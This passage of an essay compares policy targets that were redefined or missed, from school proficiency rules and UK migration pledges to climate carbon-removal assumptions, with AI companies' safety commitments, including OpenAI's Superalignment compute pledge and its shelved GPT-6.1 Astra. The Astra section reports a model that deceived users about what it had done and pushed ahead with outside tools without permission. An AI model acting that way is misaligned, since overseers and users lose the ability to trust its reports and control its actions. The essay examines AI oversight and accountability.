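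States could also postpone most of the required improvement. For the first few years, California required 13.6 per cent of primary school pupils to be proficient in English, then 24.4 per cent until 2007. After that the requirement rose by 10.8 percentage points every year until it reached 100 per cent in 2014. No large school system had improved nearly that fast, but other politicians would probably be in office by the time the steep increases began.

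Federal researchers used a national test to compare the states' standards. If 80 per cent of a state's pupils passed the state's own test, the researchers found the national test score that 80 per cent of its pupils had beaten, and used that score to measure how hard the state's test was to pass. They found that 15 states had lowered at least one of their standards between 2005 and 2007, while fewer had raised any.

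By 2011 about half of all public schools were missing their yearly targets. Congress couldn't agree on a new law, so from 2012 the Obama administration offered states waivers from the 2014 deadline if they adopted other reforms, and more than 40 states accepted. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 in a dispute over whether to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. Nearly nine in ten of its schools then counted as failing, including many that parents were happy with, so the label was little help in deciding which schools needed attention. Congress replaced the law in 2015 and let states choose their own goals.

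In a 2011 paper, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that the No Child Left Behind Act had raised younger pupils' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but had no clear effect on reading. They compared states that had already been penalising schools for poor results with states where penalties were new. They used scores from the national test, which carried no penalties, so schools had little reason to game it. AI regulators could likewise keep a second set of tests that developers never see and that don't determine whether a model passes.

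The law's weakness was that states could change what the target meant without changing the number. AI companies can do the same with terms such as "acceptable risk", and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it took effect.

### Tens of thousands

In January 2010, a few months before he became Britain's prime minister, David Cameron said he wanted to reduce net migration to the "tens of thousands" a year. Net migration is the number of people who move to a country minus the number who leave, and at the time it was about 250,000. The government could not control much of it, because citizens of other European Union countries had a right to live in Britain and the total would go up if fewer British people emigrated.

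In 2010 David Cameron pledged to cut the UK's annual net migration to the tens of thousands. It never fell below about 150,000, and by 2015 it had passed 300,000. The Conservatives still repeated the pledge in their 2015 and 2017 manifestos. In May 2017 the Evening Standard, newly edited by Cameron's former finance minister, George Osborne, wrote that no senior cabinet member supported it in private. Boris Johnson dropped it after becoming prime minister in 2019.

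The political scientist Christina Boswell, who studied British immigration targets in *Manufacturing Political Trust* (2018), suggests that governments adopt targets like this for two purposes. One is to discipline officials, by setting out what they should achieve and making it possible to check whether they have. The other is to show voters that politicians are serious. A number seems precise and anyone can check it, so a politician who names one appears to be taking a risk. These purposes conflict, because a bold number is a better signal to voters, but officials need a number they have some means of reaching.

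Boswell's account also helps to explain why the pledge lasted so long. Dropping it would have been a signal too, and many voters would have concluded that the government had stopped caring about immigration. Ministers therefore put up with embarrassing figures every three months rather than make the more embarrassing announcement that they were abandoning the pledge.

Because the government kept the target but couldn't limit migration from the EU, officials put more pressure on groups they could control, such as foreign students and the spouses of British citizens. Net migration was also poorly measured. The estimates relied on interviews with a sample of travellers at ports and airports, and the margin of error was about 35,000 either way. If the government had reduced net migration to exactly 100,000, the published figure could easily have been 70,000 or 130,000.

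An AI company that announces a very low limit on catastrophic risk might be signalling in the same way. Because nobody can measure that risk, the company would avoid the embarrassment Cameron faced every quarter when figures showed he was missing his target.

### Carbon removal on paper

Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever released, so scientists can estimate how much more can be released before warming reaches a given limit. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, put this remaining budget at about 580 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. People were then releasing about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the budget in about 14 years.

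People can release more carbon dioxide and still meet the 1.5°C target if they later take some of it back out of the air. If they remove 400 billion tonnes by the end of the century, they can release 980 billion tonnes in total, or 23 years' worth at the 2018 rate. This assumption keeps the target feasible for another nine years, even if nobody cuts emissions any faster. The temperature might go above 1.5°C for a few decades before coming down.

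For a long time, the main technology in these calculations was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Farmers grow plants, which absorb carbon dioxide, and power stations burn them, capture the gas and bury it. Sabine Fuss and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that 101 of the 116 scenarios the IPCC had collected for staying within about 2°C relied on it. Hardly anyone had built such a power station. Ten years later, new removal methods, including this one, were taking about 1.3 million tonnes a year out of the air, according to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. Removing 400 billion tonnes over 50 years would require about 6,000 times that rate.

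Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued in a 2020 paper that this was part of a pattern. They divided the history of climate targets into five phases, from the vague aim of stabilising the climate to the temperature limits agreed in Paris. In each phase, modellers added promising technologies to their scenarios, from nuclear power to carbon removal, and governments could then adopt a target that looked achievable without large immediate cuts in emissions. When the technologies were not deployed on the expected scale, a new kind of target emerged, supported by new technologies. McLaren and Markusson call the result "policy prevarication".

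Modellers fairly reply that a scenario shows what would have to happen for the world to meet a target and doesn't predict that it will. Some carbon removal will also be necessary whatever governments do, because nobody knows how to eliminate every emission from farming and aviation.

The targets also led to research. Governments at the Paris conference asked the IPCC to study a 1.5°C limit, which few scientists had examined in detail. The report showed how much carbon removal the limit would require, and governments and private funders then put money into it. In 2022, for example, a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030, to give inventors a guaranteed market. If modellers had told governments in 2014 that 2°C was out of reach, governments might have cut emissions faster, or they might have given up.

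It is hard to tell exactly when the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target has been missed. In 2024 the world was about 1.55°C warmer than before industrialisation, but the target refers to an average over many years, so one hot year doesn't break it. As long as modellers can assume more carbon dioxide removal later in the century, someone can describe the target as technically within reach.

### OpenAI's four years

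OpenAI's most ambitious safety target also relied on a technology that didn't exist. In July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a project led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The project aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run very many copies of it to do most of the research.

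OpenAI admitted that it might fail. It also said that success would involve convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved. This is a better test than many risk targets have, though the researchers might never have agreed.

The second number in the announcement should have been much easier to meet. That autumn OpenAI repeated it in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, saying it planned to give the project 20 per cent of the computing power it "had secured by June 2023". This was a fixed amount that would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in June 2023, the pledge covered 20,000 of them, which would be only 2 per cent of the total if it later had a million.

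Even so, the team doesn't seem to have received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the project, that the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Nobody had settled whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end, so OpenAI could give it very little in 2024 and still say it was on schedule.

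Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Sutskever, then a board member, had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year project and moved the remaining members to other research groups. It said this would integrate their work more deeply with its other research.

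The team had produced some useful work by then. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), studied a small version of the problem people would face in supervising a system cleverer than themselves. The researchers had a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the answers to a set of questions, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. They measured this as the share of the gap it recovered:

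share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of GPT-4 trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90 and the student scores 80, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

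In June 2024, after the team had gone, OpenAI published two other pieces of work. One was a method for breaking GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people can interpret. The other was a model that helps people find mistakes in computer code written by other models. The company had also set up a $10 million fund for outside researchers. Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

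OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027. The company hasn't announced that it has solved the problem, and it no longer has a team of that name. The goal probably did attract researchers and attention, and it left behind methods that others could use, which is roughly what defenders of unreachable targets would predict. But OpenAI broke its promise about computing power, which it knew how to keep.

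### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI held itself to a safety standard by cancelling a model launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

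The two problems make each other worse, because a user is less likely to notice that a model has gone too far if the model misreports what it did. Both may also come partly from persistence, which customers want. In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

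Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a number for that bar or the model's scores on the two tests. Jain explained the failure by comparing the model with the previous one, so the bar may have been only that the new model should not be worse.

OpenAI had also described the earlier model's alignment in relative terms. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how many flags Astra still got, since the number could have fallen from 20 to 10 or from 2,000 to 1,000.

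xAI published a numerical limit on lying and then released a model well above it, while OpenAI cancelled a model without having published any limit. Whether a standard binds therefore doesn't depend only on having a number. OpenAI's standard had other advantages. The company could test for both problems. It also knew that a useful model could do better, because the previous one had, so nobody could argue that the requirement was impossible.

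OpenAI may also have lost little by giving up the launch. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of the earlier model, says that GPT-6.1 could largely be trained within a week. If so, OpenAI did not lose many months of work, and it already expected its future models to be more capable. It was also under pressure after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

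A fixed pass mark could even have made things worse in an earlier case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. While a limited number of staff were using it, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then let some staff use it again. If a good score on the old tests had been enough, OpenAI would have had no reason to pause access. NASA's managers also changed their standards after unexpected results, but they loosened them.

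This kind of flexibility helps only if the people using it want a stricter standard, which is hard for outsiders to check when the company publishes neither the pass mark nor the score.

### Who could change the target and who could see the miss

| Target | Who set it | Who could change it | Who could see the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ambulance and emergency waits | Ministers | Ministers, while local managers could alter the figures | Often only the organisation itself |
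| All US pupils proficient by 2014 | Congress | Congress, while states could redefine "proficient" | Everyone, but only by each state's own standard |
| UK net migration in the tens of thousands | The governing party | The governing party | Everyone, every three months |
| Warming limited to 1.5°C | Nearly all governments | The same governments, while modellers could assume more carbon removal | Nobody for certain until years afterwards |
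| Superalignment's share of computing power | OpenAI | OpenAI | A few people inside the company |
| The alignment standard for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, until the company announced it |

The government never met the migration target, even though its misses were the most visible in the table. Publicity can make people try harder or stop them from cheating, but it couldn't give British ministers control over who moved to Britain from the rest of the EU. Publicity works better when the people responsible can fix the problem. If OpenAI had published each month how many chips the Superalignment team was using, the shortfall would have been obvious by the end of 2023, and OpenAI could have quickly given the team more.

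Whether people can see that a target is being missed also depends on who controls the definitions. Parents could look up whether a school had met its target under No Child Left Behind, but few could tell that their state had made the test easier. Federal researchers could, because they had a test that the states didn't control. The ambulance services had no similar outside check on their response times, and inspectors found evidence of false records only when they looked for it.

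GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table where the organisation that set the standard took a clear loss to keep to it. That deserves some credit, but the loss was a delay of weeks, which is a mild test. California's regulators faced a much greater likely cost, and they withdrew their first electric-car quotas before carmakers had to meet them. OpenAI's standard would face a comparable test if a model far more profitable than any competitor's failed it and nobody knew how to fix the fault.

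The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. A committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit is responsible for overseeing safety, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and it can't show outsiders that the standard has stayed the same unless the company publishes that standard.

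OpenAI could publish its test results without knowing what rate of deception is safe. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), it wrote that it "cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it", and described several kinds of test and their weaknesses. If it published the results of the same two tests for every model, including GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could see whether its next release was better than the model it had shelved.
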